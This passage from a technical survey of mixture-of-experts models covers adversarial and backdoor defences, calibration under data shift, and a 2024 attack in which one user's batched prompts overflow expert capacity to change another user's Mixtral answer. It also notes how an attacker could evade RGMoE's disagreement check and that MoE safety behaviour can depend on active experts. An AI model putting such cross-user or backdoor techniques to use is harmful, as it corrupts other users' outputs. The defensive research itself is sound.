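A soft gate avoids sudden switches by running every expert. *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) uses a soft gate in DWF, a defence with nine ResNet-18 experts. DWF first trains each expert on one kind of image, much as SpecSphere prepares its two branches for different kinds of attack. One expert learns from clean images, four from images altered by FGSM, a single-step attack, and four from images altered by PGD. The strength of the FGSM attack and the number of PGD steps vary at random during training. The experts and the gate then train together on a mix of all three kinds of image, without a load-balancing loss.

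Meymani and Razavi-Far hope that the specialised training will keep the experts different enough to prevent collapse. The soft gate also allows gradients to be computed through the whole model, so an attack is not blocked by a hard switch. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in percent. SoE is an earlier defence based on a mixture of experts.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 100 steps with restarts |
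|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 92.4 | 37.0 | 37.1 |
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 88.0 | 58.3 | 58.1 |
| AdvMoE | 88.3 | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| SoE | 81.7 | 62.3 | 62.0 |
| DWF | 91.2 | 64.4 | 64.2 |

DWF's clearest advantage over SoE is its clean accuracy. Under PGD it leads by only about 2 points. The DWF figure is an average of five runs, which typically varied by about 1 point, while the SoE figure comes from one run. DWF's lead is larger under strong FGSM attacks. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, DWF stayed at 64% accuracy when the PGD attack rose from 50 to 100 steps with restarts, while AdvMoE fell from 43% to 8%.

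The absolute figures may be too high. The undefended ResNet-18 keeps 37% accuracy under PGD, whereas an undefended mixture fell to 0% under the same kind of attack in tests by Zhang, Cai and colleagues. Results for the same defence can also vary between studies. AdvMoE with a ResNet-18 design reached 51.8% on CIFAR-10 in the original study, 58.7% in tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, and 44.0% here.

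It is also unclear how much the gate contributes. DWF runs nine networks per image, so it needs about nine times as much compute as a single ResNet-18. Averaging nine robust networks might give a similar result. Meymani and Razavi-Far did not test the parts of their design separately because training the full system takes about 240 GPU-hours. They also attack only the complete model, so their results do not show whether the gate or the experts fail first.

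### Sending attacked nodes to robust experts

When a fixed expert outperforms the full mixture, the router may be failing to select robust experts. Feng, Ma and Dai (2025), in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, measured this problem in a graph mixture with 48 GNN experts, using attacks that alter the graph before training by changing edges, adding nodes or planting a backdoor.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker attaches a small pattern of nodes, called a trigger, to some training nodes and gives those training nodes a chosen label. A model that learns the association will later give that label to any node with the trigger, while classifying other nodes normally. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test nodes that receive the attacker's label.

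On the ogbn-arxiv citation network, about 20% of the experts were robust to a backdoor attack called UGBA, meaning that it succeeded against them less than 20% of the time. The ordinary router sent fewer than 20% of the attacked nodes to these experts, about what random choice would achieve, so it had learned almost nothing about which experts were robust on these nodes. An existing loss that encourages experts to form different representations increased the number of robust experts, but the router still rarely selected them.

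#### Making the experts use different neighbours

Feng and colleagues designed RGMoE to increase the number of robust experts and help the router find them. For each expert, RGMoE estimates how much information each neighbour contributes to a node's representation. It then penalises pairs of experts that rely on the same neighbours.

Suppose a node has three neighbours and expert A weights them 0.9, 0.1 and 0. If the maximum allowed cosine similarity between experts is 0.5, expert B, with weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, would be penalised because its similarity to A is 0.99. Expert C, with weights of 0.1, 0.9 and 0, would not be, because its similarity to A is 0.22. If the attacker controls the first neighbour, expert C is the least likely to be affected.

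#### Using disagreement to train the router

Experts that resist an attack on a node should disagree with experts that are fooled by it. RGMoE therefore measures how far the experts' predictions are from their average, and flags a node if this disagreement is more than one standard deviation above the mean. This rule will usually flag some nodes even if nobody has attacked the graph.

RGMoE then retrains the router. It uses the known labels of unflagged nodes, but replaces each flagged node's label, which the attacker may have set, with the experts' average prediction. It can also reduce the probability of the class that the model originally predicted.

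That last step is essential if most experts are fooled. Suppose 80% of them give the attacker's class a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0. The average is 0.8, which still favours the attacker. Multiplying this by 0.2 gives 0.16, compared with a total of 0.2 for the other classes, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives the attacker's class 0.44. The new target favours the robust minority, at least if they agree on one class. But the same correction can turn a right answer into a wrong one on a difficult, unattacked node.

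#### Results

Feng and colleagues tested three backdoor attacks on Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and ogbn-arxiv. A standard GCN gave the attacker's label to at least 89% of triggered nodes in every case, while RGMoE never exceeded 3.3%. RIGBD, an earlier backdoor defence, stayed below 6% in 11 of the 12 cases but reached 50% in the other.

To separate the effects of the two changes, Feng and colleagues removed the diversity loss, replaced the new router with random routing, or did both. The table shows attack success rates in percent for two of the backdoor attacks, GTA and DPGBA.

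| Attack and graph | Neither change | Diverse experts, random routing | New router only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, Pubmed | 72.5 | 72.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| GTA, ogbn-arxiv | 79.6 | 78.7 | 18.4 | 3.2 |
| DPGBA, Pubmed | 82.2 | 25.3 | 82.0 | 0.6 |
| DPGBA, ogbn-arxiv | 97.6 | 2.0 | 90.9 | 0.0 |

Under GTA, the router matters most. Random routing fails even with diverse experts, but the new router selects enough robust ones. Under DPGBA, the new router fails without diverse experts, presumably because too few experts are robust. With diverse experts on ogbn-arxiv, even random routing almost eliminates the attack, so the new router can add little.

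The number of experts also matters. With 12 experts, DPGBA succeeded on more than 25% of triggered nodes on three of the four graphs, and results varied widely between runs. With 48 experts, the success rate was close to zero. The larger mixture needs considerably more computation than a single GCN because it runs eight experts per node and a separate GNN as the router.

RGMoE can also reduce accuracy on clean nodes. In the GTA experiments, it scored 42.1% on Flickr and 57.5% on ogbn-arxiv, while the mixture with neither change scored 49.4% and 61.2%. In the DPGBA experiments, clean accuracy was slightly higher with both changes on both graphs.

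The advantage is smaller against attacks that aim to reduce overall accuracy. When an attacker changed 10% of the edges on ogbn-arxiv, RGMoE scored 39.9%, compared with 37.6% for the best alternative and 34.5% for a GCN. Its lead was larger on Flickr, where it scored 50.2% and the best alternative scored 43.5%. On the much smaller Cora graph, SoftMedian, which limits the influence of unusual neighbours, beat RGMoE at every attack strength. Against node injection, RGMoE scored highest on Flickr, ogbn-arxiv and Cora, but by at most 1.6 points.

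These tests use existing attacks, which do not target the disagreement signal. An attacker who knew about the signal could look for a trigger that makes every expert predict the attacker's label. The experts would then agree, so RGMoE would not flag the node and the router would learn that label as if it were correct.

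## Mixtures that lose calibration when the data shift

Even without an attacker, a mixture can become unreliable if the mix of inputs changes after training, because its predicted probabilities may stop matching how often the outcomes occur. Wong and colleagues examine how much routing contributes to this problem. They assume that every expert is calibrated on the training data that the router gives it. This assumption favours the mixture because it rules out unreliable experts as the cause. Calibrating the experts therefore can't fix the problem, and any remaining failure must come from routing and averaging.

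### One expert per input

Under hard routing, calibration depends only on which expert the router picks and what probability that expert outputs. If h(X) is the chosen expert for input X, the relevant pair is

S = (h(X), f_{h(X)}(X)).

The experts are calibrated if, for every expert k and probability p, a share p of the training inputs with S = (k, p) are positive. The mixture then stays calibrated on new data whenever

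P_test(Y | S) = P_train(Y | S),

which means that the labels behave as before once we know the expert and its output.

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a statement is true, and its router sends mathematics to one expert and history to another. During training, 80% of the statements are about history, but in use 80% are about mathematics. If the mix of statements within each subject stays the same, 90% of the mathematics statements that get a 0.9 are still true. The shift changes how often the model uses each expert, but not how likely a statement is to be true given that expert's output.

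### Different mixes with the same output

Under soft routing, several experts share each input, so Wong and colleagues use a weighted definition of calibration. With r_k(X) as the router's weight for expert k, the condition is

E_train[r_k(X)·(Y − f_k(X)) | f_k(X) = p] = 0 for every p.

An expert's errors must therefore balance out at each of its own outputs, counting each input in proportion to the expert's weight on it. But the model's output is the average over experts, and very different mixes of weights and predictions can produce the same average:

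| | Weights | Expert outputs | Mixture's output | Share of inputs that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix A | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.7 | 80% |
| Mix B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.7 | 60% |

If the two mixes are equally common, 70% of the inputs with an output of 0.7 are positive, which matches the output. If mix A becomes nine times as common as mix B, the share rises to 0.9·80% + 0.1·60% = 78%, even though the inputs and the experts' outputs on them stay the same. Wong and colleagues call this kind of shift routing-induced reweighting.

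Their description of the experts as still calibrated on their own weighted data after such a shift is not quite right. If all the experts are calibrated on a dataset, adding up their calibration conditions gives E[Y − f(X)] = 0, so the mixture's average output must match the average outcome there. After the shift, the outcomes in the example exceed the outputs by 0.08 on average. Unless errors at other outputs cancel this, at least one expert has lost its calibration on the new data. Checking the experts on fresh labelled data could therefore catch some of these failures.

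Hard routing can also lose calibration when the data shift within a single region. Suppose the mathematics expert gives 0.7 to algebra statements that are true 80% of the time and to geometry statements that are true 60% of the time. It is calibrated when the two are equally common, but a surge in algebra makes 0.7 too low. The guarantee for hard routing covers changes in how often the router uses each expert, but not every change in the inputs that expert receives.

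### The condition for surviving every reweighting

Proposition 4.1 in the paper makes the weakness of soft routing precise. Let S now stand for the full configuration, meaning all the router's weights and all the experts' outputs, and let m(S) be the share of training inputs with that configuration that are positive. A shift multiplies the frequency of each configuration by a factor a(S) ≥ 0, which averages 1 over the training data, and leaves the labels within each configuration unchanged. The calibration error at output p is then

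E_test[Y − f(X) | f(X) = p] = E_train[a(S)·(m(S) − p) | f(X) = p] / E_train[a(S) | f(X) = p].

In the example, a is 1.8 for mix A and 0.2 for mix B. The numerator is 0.5·1.8·0.1 − 0.5·0.2·0.1 = 0.08 and the denominator is 1, so the formula gives the same error of 0.08.

According to the proposition, the mixture stays calibrated under every shift of this kind if and only if m(S) = f(X) for essentially every configuration. The condition is necessary because, if some configurations have a higher share of positives than the mixture's output, a shift could leave only those. The mixture's outputs would then be too low, with no other configurations to cancel the error.

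This condition allows no errors at all, whereas ordinary calibration only requires the errors at each output to cancel on average. It is also much harder to check than the condition for hard routing, because with four experts a configuration consists of eight numbers, while the hard-routing pair is one expert's identity and one probability.

As with errors in the gate, the inputs most at risk are those where several experts share the weight and disagree.

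### Averaging can miscalibrate without a shift

Averaging calibrated experts that disagree can produce miscalibrated predictions even if the data never change. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, proved that a fixed average of different calibrated forecasts, with positive weights, is always too spread out. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, similarly concluded that averaged image classifiers can be underconfident even when each one is calibrated.

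Suppose an event depends on two independent clues, each present half the time. The event is certain if both clues are present, impossible if neither is, and has a 50% chance otherwise. One expert sees only the first clue and the other sees only the second, so each correctly outputs 0.75 if its clue is present and 0.25 if not. Averaging their outputs gives 0.75 when the event is certain and 0.25 when it is impossible.

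A router that varies the weights doesn't escape this. Multiplying each expert's calibration condition by that expert's output and adding the results gives

E[f·(Y − f)] = E[Σ_k r_k·(f_k − f)²].

The right-hand side is the average disagreement between the experts, weighted by the router. The left-hand side is zero for any calibrated mixture. So if the experts are perfectly calibrated, the mixture can be perfectly calibrated on the training data only if experts that share an input agree on it. Otherwise, its outputs tend to be too cautious even before the data shift. The errors can cancel at one particular output, as they do at 0.7 in the example, but not at every output.

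This caution may be useful when a shift makes the experts overconfident. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) averaged groups of three classifiers and compared calibrating them before and after averaging. Calibrating first worked better on shifted data, while calibrating the average tended to work better on the original data. This is plausibly because averaging calibrated classifiers lowers their confidence, which offsets some of the overconfidence from the shift.

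### Training on reweighted data

Wong and colleagues cannot target the fragile configurations directly, because nobody knows in advance which ones will become more common. They use the training loss as a rough guide, since it tends to be high where the mixture's output fits the label badly. Their method, Robust MoE, gives example i in a batch the weight

q_i = exp(η·L_i) / (exp(η·L_1) + … + exp(η·L_n)),

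where L_i is the mixture's cross-entropy loss on that example, and then minimises the weighted loss Σ q_i·L_i. At η = 0 this is ordinary training, and a higher η puts more weight on high-loss examples. In the experiments η is 2, which makes the weight proportional to 1/p², where p is the probability of the true class. Three examples with true-class probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 would get weights of about 0.04, 0.10 and 0.86. Real batches are less lopsided. On CIFAR-10 images, the weights in a batch of 128 were about as spread out as equal weights on 93 examples.

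Among all the weightings that raise the average loss to a given level, this one stays closest to equal weights, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It also leads to a guarantee:

loss on shifted data ≤ robust training loss + KL(shifted data ‖ training data)/η.

If the shares of the two mixes shift from 50/50 to 90/10, the KL divergence is about 0.37, so with η = 2 the last term is 0.18. The guarantee assumes that the robust loss is measured over the whole training distribution, and it bounds the prediction loss rather than the calibration error.

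The method's reweighting can also hurt calibration. Among inputs that look identical, those with the rarer label have a higher loss, so that label counts for more than its true frequency. Suppose every input in a large batch has a 90% chance of being positive and the model must give them all the same probability. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest at 0.9, but the Robust MoE loss with η = 2 is lowest at about 0.62. Training on this loss therefore encourages underconfidence, whether or not the model has a router.

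The second version, Robust Filtered, adds the ordinary average loss over the batch to a reweighted loss over selected examples. It selects an example if the mixture has a higher loss than the best expert, or if the weighted disagreement between the experts exceeds 0.01. This is meant to skip examples that are hard for reasons unrelated to routing, such as wrong labels.

The first criterion is very easy to meet. A weighted average can't give the true class a higher probability than the best expert does, and the threshold for the difference in their losses is only 0.000001. If two equally weighted experts give the true class probabilities of 0.90 and 0.91, the average's loss differs from the best expert's by about 0.005, so the example qualifies. The filter may therefore remove few examples, in which case much of the difference between the two versions comes from the added ordinary loss.

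### Results on images and comments

The mixtures have four linear experts and a small soft router on top of a shared network. Wong and colleagues tested them on three kinds of shift:

- **Ambiguous images.** CIFAR-10H adds labels from about 50 people to each CIFAR-10 test image. The hard subset contains the 327 of 10,000 images on which fewer than 70% of people agreed.
- **New visual styles.** PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. The model trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth.
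- **Comments about identity groups.** CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic. The hard subset is the 41% of test comments that mention groups such as women or Muslims, for which toxicity classifiers often raise false alarms.

They compared the two methods with a single classifier, an ordinary mixture and two methods designed to improve calibration, MoCaE and FGR. MoCaE calibrates each expert before combining them. Oksuz, Kuzucu and colleagues developed it in *MOCAE* (2023) for object detectors, whose confidence scores were not comparable. FGR, from *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), was not designed for mixtures. It filters fine detail out of some training images and removes the part of a training step that would worsen calibration on the original data.

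The measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are sorted into 15 bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. A lower ECE is better. The table shows averages over five runs, with accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy, all | ECE, all | Accuracy, hard | ECE, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
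| CIFAR-10H, single classifier | 92.2 | 0.054 | 64.8 | 0.276 |
| CIFAR-10H, ordinary mixture | 92.0 | 0.055 | 63.7 | 0.281 |
| CIFAR-10H, MoCaE | 92.0 | 0.049 | 63.7 | 0.262 |
| CIFAR-10H, FGR | 91.9 | 0.051 | 64.3 | 0.262 |
| CIFAR-10H, Robust MoE | 90.4 | 0.090 | 61.2 | 0.074 |
| CIFAR-10H, Robust Filtered | 91.0 | 0.013 | 62.4 | 0.122 |
| CivilComments, single classifier | 91.3 | 0.069 | 86.7 | 0.105 |
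| CivilComments, ordinary mixture | 91.2 | 0.071 | 86.6 | 0.108 |
| CivilComments, MoCaE | 91.2 | 0.066 | 86.6 | 0.101 |
| CivilComments, FGR | 90.6 | 0.044 | 85.7 | 0.065 |
| CivilComments, Robust MoE | 91.4 | 0.025 | 86.8 | 0.037 |
| CivilComments, Robust Filtered | 91.5 | 0.027 | 86.9 | 0.040 |

Both robust methods succeeded most clearly on CivilComments, where they cut the calibration error on the hard comments by more than 60% without reducing accuracy. The error fell for all eight identity groups.

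On CIFAR-10H, Robust MoE nearly eliminates the calibration error on ambiguous images. There are only 327 of these, so even a perfectly calibrated model could have an error of around 0.06 by chance if its confidences were spread over ten bins. But the error over all images rises from 0.055 to 0.090. Robust MoE's average confidence is 80% while its accuracy is 90%, so it is underconfident on ordinary images, as the calculation with the 90% label suggests. Robust Filtered has the lowest error over all images and still more than halves the error on the ambiguous ones.

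The results on PACS are more mixed. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, followed by ECE.

| Unseen style | Ordinary mixture | Robust MoE | Robust Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 94.1 / 0.033 | 93.1 / 0.018 | 93.0 / 0.016 |
| Art painting | 76.7 / 0.141 | 69.2 / 0.088 | 73.2 / 0.075 |
| Cartoon | 73.2 / 0.171 | 72.3 / 0.108 | 71.8 / 0.135 |
| Sketch | 66.7 / 0.183 | 66.6 / 0.033 | 67.0 / 0.065 |

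On sketches, both methods greatly improve calibration with almost no effect on accuracy. On paintings, Robust MoE loses 7.5 points of accuracy and Robust Filtered loses 3.5. On photographs, calibration error was already low. PACS also goes beyond the theory, which covers changes in how often familiar configurations occur. A model that has never seen a sketch may encounter new configurations, or familiar ones whose label probabilities have changed.

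### How much of the error comes from routing

On the hard subsets, a single classifier with no router is about as badly calibrated as the ordinary mixture. Its ECE is 0.276 against the mixture's 0.281 on CIFAR-10H, and 0.105 against 0.108 on CivilComments. Routing can break calibration in theory, but these figures suggest that it causes little of the error here. Averaging calibrated experts that disagree should make a mixture underconfident, but the ordinary mixture has an average confidence of 0.98 on CIFAR-10H and an accuracy of 92%, so the experts themselves are probably overconfident.

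Wong and colleagues take MoCaE's small gains as evidence that calibrating the experts is not enough. This evidence would be more convincing if MoCaE had calibrated them well. MoCaE uses temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-probabilities by a constant chosen on held-out data and converts the results back into probabilities. When Wong and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the ordinary mixture as a whole, the ECE over all CIFAR-10H images fell only from 0.055 to 0.049. The held-out images were of the same kind as the test images, so a well-chosen constant should have removed most of the overconfidence. The fitting procedure may have stopped too early, which would make both MoCaE and the scaled baselines look worse than they should.

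With that caveat, the robust methods are still better calibrated after temperature scaling. On the ambiguous images, Robust MoE then has an ECE of 0.115, compared with 0.241 for MoCaE. Robust MoE's confidence also falls more on ambiguous images than on clear ones, so it does not just lower every output by the same amount.

The experiments don't include a single classifier trained with the robust loss, so they don't show whether the remedy depends on routing. Such a classifier would plausibly do well, since Roschewitz and colleagues found that, without any correction after training, combining two standard techniques for discouraging overconfident outputs gave single classifiers the best calibration on shifted data in seven of eight datasets. The experiments also lack a hard-routed mixture, so they don't test the paper's central comparison between hard and soft routing.

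ECE averages the errors within each bin, so it can hide the cancellation that makes soft routing fragile. In the example with mixes A and B, ECE is zero before the shift. Comparing the true rates for different mixes at the same output would reveal the problem earlier, but it requires enough labelled data for each mix.

### What hard routing does not protect

Soft routing is more expressive than hard routing between the same experts, but its calibration is provably preserved under fewer kinds of data shift. This gives designers a reason to prefer hard routing if they expect the proportions of known input types to change and can calibrate each expert separately.

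But this advantage does not imply accuracy, since even an expert that gives every input in its region the same probability can be calibrated. It also does not protect against attacks, because the guarantee requires the label distribution to stay the same for each expert and output. An attacker looks for inputs that violate this condition, such as images that an expert misclassifies with a confidence of 0.9.

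The top-k routing in most large language models fits neither half of the theory neatly, because it selects experts abruptly but then averages their outputs. In *Variational Routing*, Li and Wicker (2026) found that small random noise in the input often changes which experts such models select. Choosing experts partly at random, while still strongly favouring those with high scores, improved both calibration and accuracy, so a fixed choice of experts is not automatically better calibrated. Their full method learns how uncertain the router should be about each token. Across three families of language models, it made routing 38% more stable under noise and cut ECE by up to 94%.

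Another approach makes the experts more tolerant of bad routing. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) tests this by replacing each token's highest-ranked experts with middle-ranked ones. Loss rose 4.3% less than in a model with ordinary training, so most of the damage remained.

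## Routing that depends on other users' inputs

An attacker usually has to change a router's input to mislead it. In some MoE language models, however, the experts that process a token also depend on what else the server is processing. Servers combine several users' requests into a batch to use the hardware more efficiently. If each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch, one user's tokens can take places that another user's tokens would otherwise have had.

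### Why experts have a limit

Large models spread their experts over many processors, and a layer cannot finish until its busiest expert does. The load can be very uneven. In *CIPHER-MoE*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash on specialised data, and 10% of the experts handled more than 88% of the work. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran out of memory before it completed one training step. Load-balancing losses even out the work on average, but an individual batch can still overload an expert.

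A capacity limit prevents this. The usual formula is

places per expert = C·k·T/n,

where T is the number of tokens in the batch, n is the number of experts and k is the number of experts per token. If the router spread the tokens evenly, each expert would receive kT/n of them. The capacity factor C determines how much unevenness the system tolerates. With 96 tokens, eight experts and top-2 routing, the even share is 24, so C = 1.5 gives each expert 36 places.

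When an expert is full, some systems drop the assignment and others send the token to another expert that has room. An MoE layer adds its experts' outputs to the token's existing representation, so a token that no expert processes still passes to the next layer, unchanged.

Suppose a token's two experts have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and would output 5 and 1. The layer normally adds 0.6·5 + 0.4·1 = 3.4. If the first expert is full and the system drops that assignment without rescaling the other weight, the layer adds only 0.4. If the system instead sends the token to a third expert that outputs 2 and keeps the weight of 0.6, the layer adds 1.6. The token and the router's scores are the same in all three cases.

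### Six tokens for four places

Suppose an expert has room for four tokens, and the router assigns it three from Ana's prompt and three from Ben's. Ana's tokens A1, A2 and A3 have router scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7. Ben's tokens B1, B2 and B3 have scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. Two of the six tokens won't fit, and the system's rule determines which.

| Rule | Tokens with a place | Tokens over the limit |
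|---|---|---|
| Batch order, Ana first | A1, A2, A3, B1 | B2, B3 |
| Batch order, Ben first | B1, B2, B3, A1 | A2, A3 |
| Highest score first | A1, B1, A3, B3 | A2, B2 |

If Ana's prompt had only one token for this expert, all of Ben's would fit under any of these rules.

*Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) describes batch order as the default rule for filling experts. Under this rule, the tokens at the end are excluded most often. *OpenMoE* (2024) gives the example of an expert that handles line breaks. If a text starts with many line breaks, they can fill the expert and exclude every later token that the router assigns to it. The 2021 paper proposes ranking tokens by priority instead. Ranking removes the effect of order, but tokens from different users still compete for space.

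In expert-choice routing, each expert picks its highest-scoring tokens from the batch. This gives every expert the same load, but some tokens may get no expert. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) reports that when 100 to 1,000 experts each pick very few tokens, the share of dropped tokens can exceed 40–50% in some layers. The method is also poorly suited to text generation because it leaks information about future tokens (*Slicing and Dicing*, 2026). *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) warns that this kind of routing can put the privacy of other users' prompts at risk.

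### The 2024 demonstration

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* that one user could exploit a capacity limit to change another user's answer. They used Mixtral-8×7B, an open model with eight experts per layer and top-2 routing. Mixtral has no capacity limit by default, so it was not vulnerable until they limited each expert to 38 places, filled in batch order.

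The batch contained eight prompts of 12 tokens each. The attacker controlled seven of the prompts, could place the victim's prompt last, and could see the model's next-token probabilities. The attacker did not need access to the model's weights.

The victim's prompt asked for 1 + 1. The model initially gave "2" a probability of 25.9% and "1" about 20%. One expert was full, with 37 tokens from the other prompts and one from the victim's. The attacker's changes gave the victim's place to a token from another prompt, so that expert no longer processed the victim's token. This loss and the resulting changes in later layers made "1" the most likely answer.

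The right answer was easy to change because it led by only about 6 percentage points. Hayes and colleagues used a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and they did not test an answer that the model gave with high confidence. When they put the same attacking prompts in a batch with two other sums, the probability of the right answer fell by less than 2 points each time, and one of the two answers changed.

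The attack worked when each expert could take 20% or 40% of the tokens in the batch, but failed at 50% and above. With eight experts and top-2 routing, 50% is twice the even share. The attack also failed when the victim's prompt came first. Coming first does not fully protect a prompt, because the default rule assigns every token's first-choice expert before any second choices, so other users' first choices can still fill an expert that the victim's tokens need as their second choice.

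In a separate test, the attacker could see inside the model and tried to keep the victim's tokens from reaching one expert. That expert had been processing six of the victim's 12 tokens, and the attack excluded all six.

#### What stopped the attack

Removing the limit stops the attack completely, as Hayes and colleagues confirmed on the unmodified Mixtral. They also found that each of three other changes stopped the attack they had used:

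- **Shuffling the batch.** The attacker can no longer choose the victim's position. For sensitive requests, an operator could also run the prompt twice in different orders and check whether the outputs differ significantly.
- **Raising the limit.** The attacker needs more tokens to fill an expert, but the operator gives up some of the savings in memory and computation.
- **Choosing experts at random, in proportion to the router's weights.** The attacker can no longer be sure which experts the victim's tokens will need.

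None of the three comes with a guarantee. Hayes and colleagues expected their search for attacking prompts to be extremely inefficient, so a better search might succeed where theirs failed. They described the setting as a toy and were unsure whether the attack posed a practical risk to deployed models.

### What current models do

Several large models now have no capacity limit. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model drops no tokens during training or inference. During training, DeepSeek-V3 adds a bias to each expert's score when selecting experts, lowering the bias for overloaded experts and raising it for underused ones. At inference, it relies on deployment measures such as extra copies of busy experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps V3's settings except where its report specifies a change, so it presumably doesn't drop tokens either. In its first few layers, V4 chooses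 experts from the token's identity alone, so other users cannot influence the choice there.

Other developers have compared the two approaches. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that a 20-billion-parameter model had a consistently higher training loss with dropping, and the developers trained the full model without it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found no meaningful difference in quality between capacity factors of 1.0 and 1.5 in short runs, but its developers also chose to drop nothing. This made early training steps about 15% slower, though the gap narrowed as the router learned to balance the load. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a widely used training library that uses dropless routing by default.

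Some recent models are still trained with capacity limits. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes a model trained with them for efficiency, and Li, Meng and colleagues reintroduced them for models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, speeding up training by a factor of 1.10 to 1.94. In their tests, dropping excess assignments gave better results than sending them to other experts. They suggest that redirected tokens interfere with those experts' specialisations. A limit applied only in training does not let users affect one another, because training batches contain only the developer's data.

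The 2024 attack needs a model that limits each expert's capacity while serving users, and at least one recent model does this. *TuringLLM* (2026) describes a model that applies such a limit during prefill, when it processes the prompt before starting to write. A large shared expert still processes every token, including those that lose a routed expert. This should reduce the effect of losing one, but the output can still depend on the other tokens competing for that expert. Whether one user could affect another also depends on whether the server processes their prompts together.

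### Answers that vary without a limit

A model that drops nothing can still answer the same prompt differently in different batches. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The fastest order of operations depends on the size of the batch, so a busy server may round a user's numbers differently from a quiet one.

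Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect on Qwen3-235B-A22B, an MoE model. The researchers asked it about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always having it choose the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which are low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

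This also happens in models without experts, but top-k routing can make it worse because a rounding error can swap two nearly tied experts. *IsoMoE* (2026) notes that such variation makes reinforcement learning unstable, especially with MoE routing. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models are also particularly vulnerable to it, because a small early difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

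Rounding is less useful to an attacker than a capacity limit. Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation to batch size, not to information leaking between requests. An attacker could change the batch size by sending more requests, but would have no obvious way to steer the victim's output towards a particular error.

The main obstacle to batch-invariant kernels has been speed. In the lab's test on a smaller model, 1,000 responses took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with its best batch-invariant version. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing a reproducible answer can cut a whole batch's throughput by 56%, and suggests that this may be why operators rarely use such kernels for live services. Newer systems lose less speed. *CoRun* (2026) gives each request the same answer whatever else is running, with 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant methods,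 and DeepSeek-V4's developers report that their batch-invariant kernels add minimal overhead.

### Where the risk remains

The 2024 attack does not work on a model that drops no tokens, unless the server limits how many tokens each expert accepts. Whoever runs an open model chooses the software, and could add such a limit to save money. Hayes and colleagues made Mixtral vulnerable by changing its routing code, without retraining it. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes a limit of this kind to speed up existing models. This limit keeps each expert's highest-scoring tokens, so shuffling the batch would not protect a user whose tokens score lower than an attacker's.

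Other methods for saving money make routing depend on the batch without limiting the number of tokens per expert. When a model generates text, it processes one new token per user at each step and spends much of the time loading experts from memory. Each token needs only a few experts, but different tokens need different ones. *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 32 tokens uses 62% of all experts and a batch of 64 uses 95%. Loading fewer experts is faster, so XShare selects them for the batch as a whole. *BASE* (2026) also sets a maximum number of experts per batch and chooses the set that it predicts will change the layer's output least. An expert that matters to only one user may then be left out in favor of experts that matter to many.

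*Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) limits this dependence. Each token keeps a few of its highest-scoring experts whatever else is in the batch, and can also use experts that the server has already loaded for other tokens. Other users' inputs can therefore affect only the additional experts, which usually have less weight.

A lost or replaced expert may affect a model's safety as well as its accuracy. *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the safety behaviour of MoE language models can depend on which experts are active.

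Operators can check for batch-dependent routing by running the same prompt in batches with different contents and recording which experts process each token. Batch-invariant kernels rule out rounding as the cause of any differences. If the selected experts still change with the other prompts when using these kernels and always picking the most likely next token, the routing rule lets one user's input affect the routing of another's.

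## Small models that decide when to call a larger one

In a cascade, a small model processes every input first, and a larger model takes over only when the small one is unsure. The gate's signal is the small model's confidence in its own answer, as in Mowst, but here the choice is hard. If p(x) is the probability that the small model gives its top answer, the rule is

output(x) = small(x) if p(x) ≥ τ, and large(x) otherwise,

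where τ is the deferral threshold. A higher τ sends more inputs to the large model.

Because the small model always runs, deferring an input takes more compute than sending it straight to the large model. In an example from *I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025), the small model uses 20% as much compute as the large one. If the gate defers a share r of the inputs, the average compute per input is 0.2 + r times that of the large model. Compared with using the large model alone, deferring 30% of inputs halves the compute, deferring 80% saves nothing, and deferring all of them takes 1.2 times as much.

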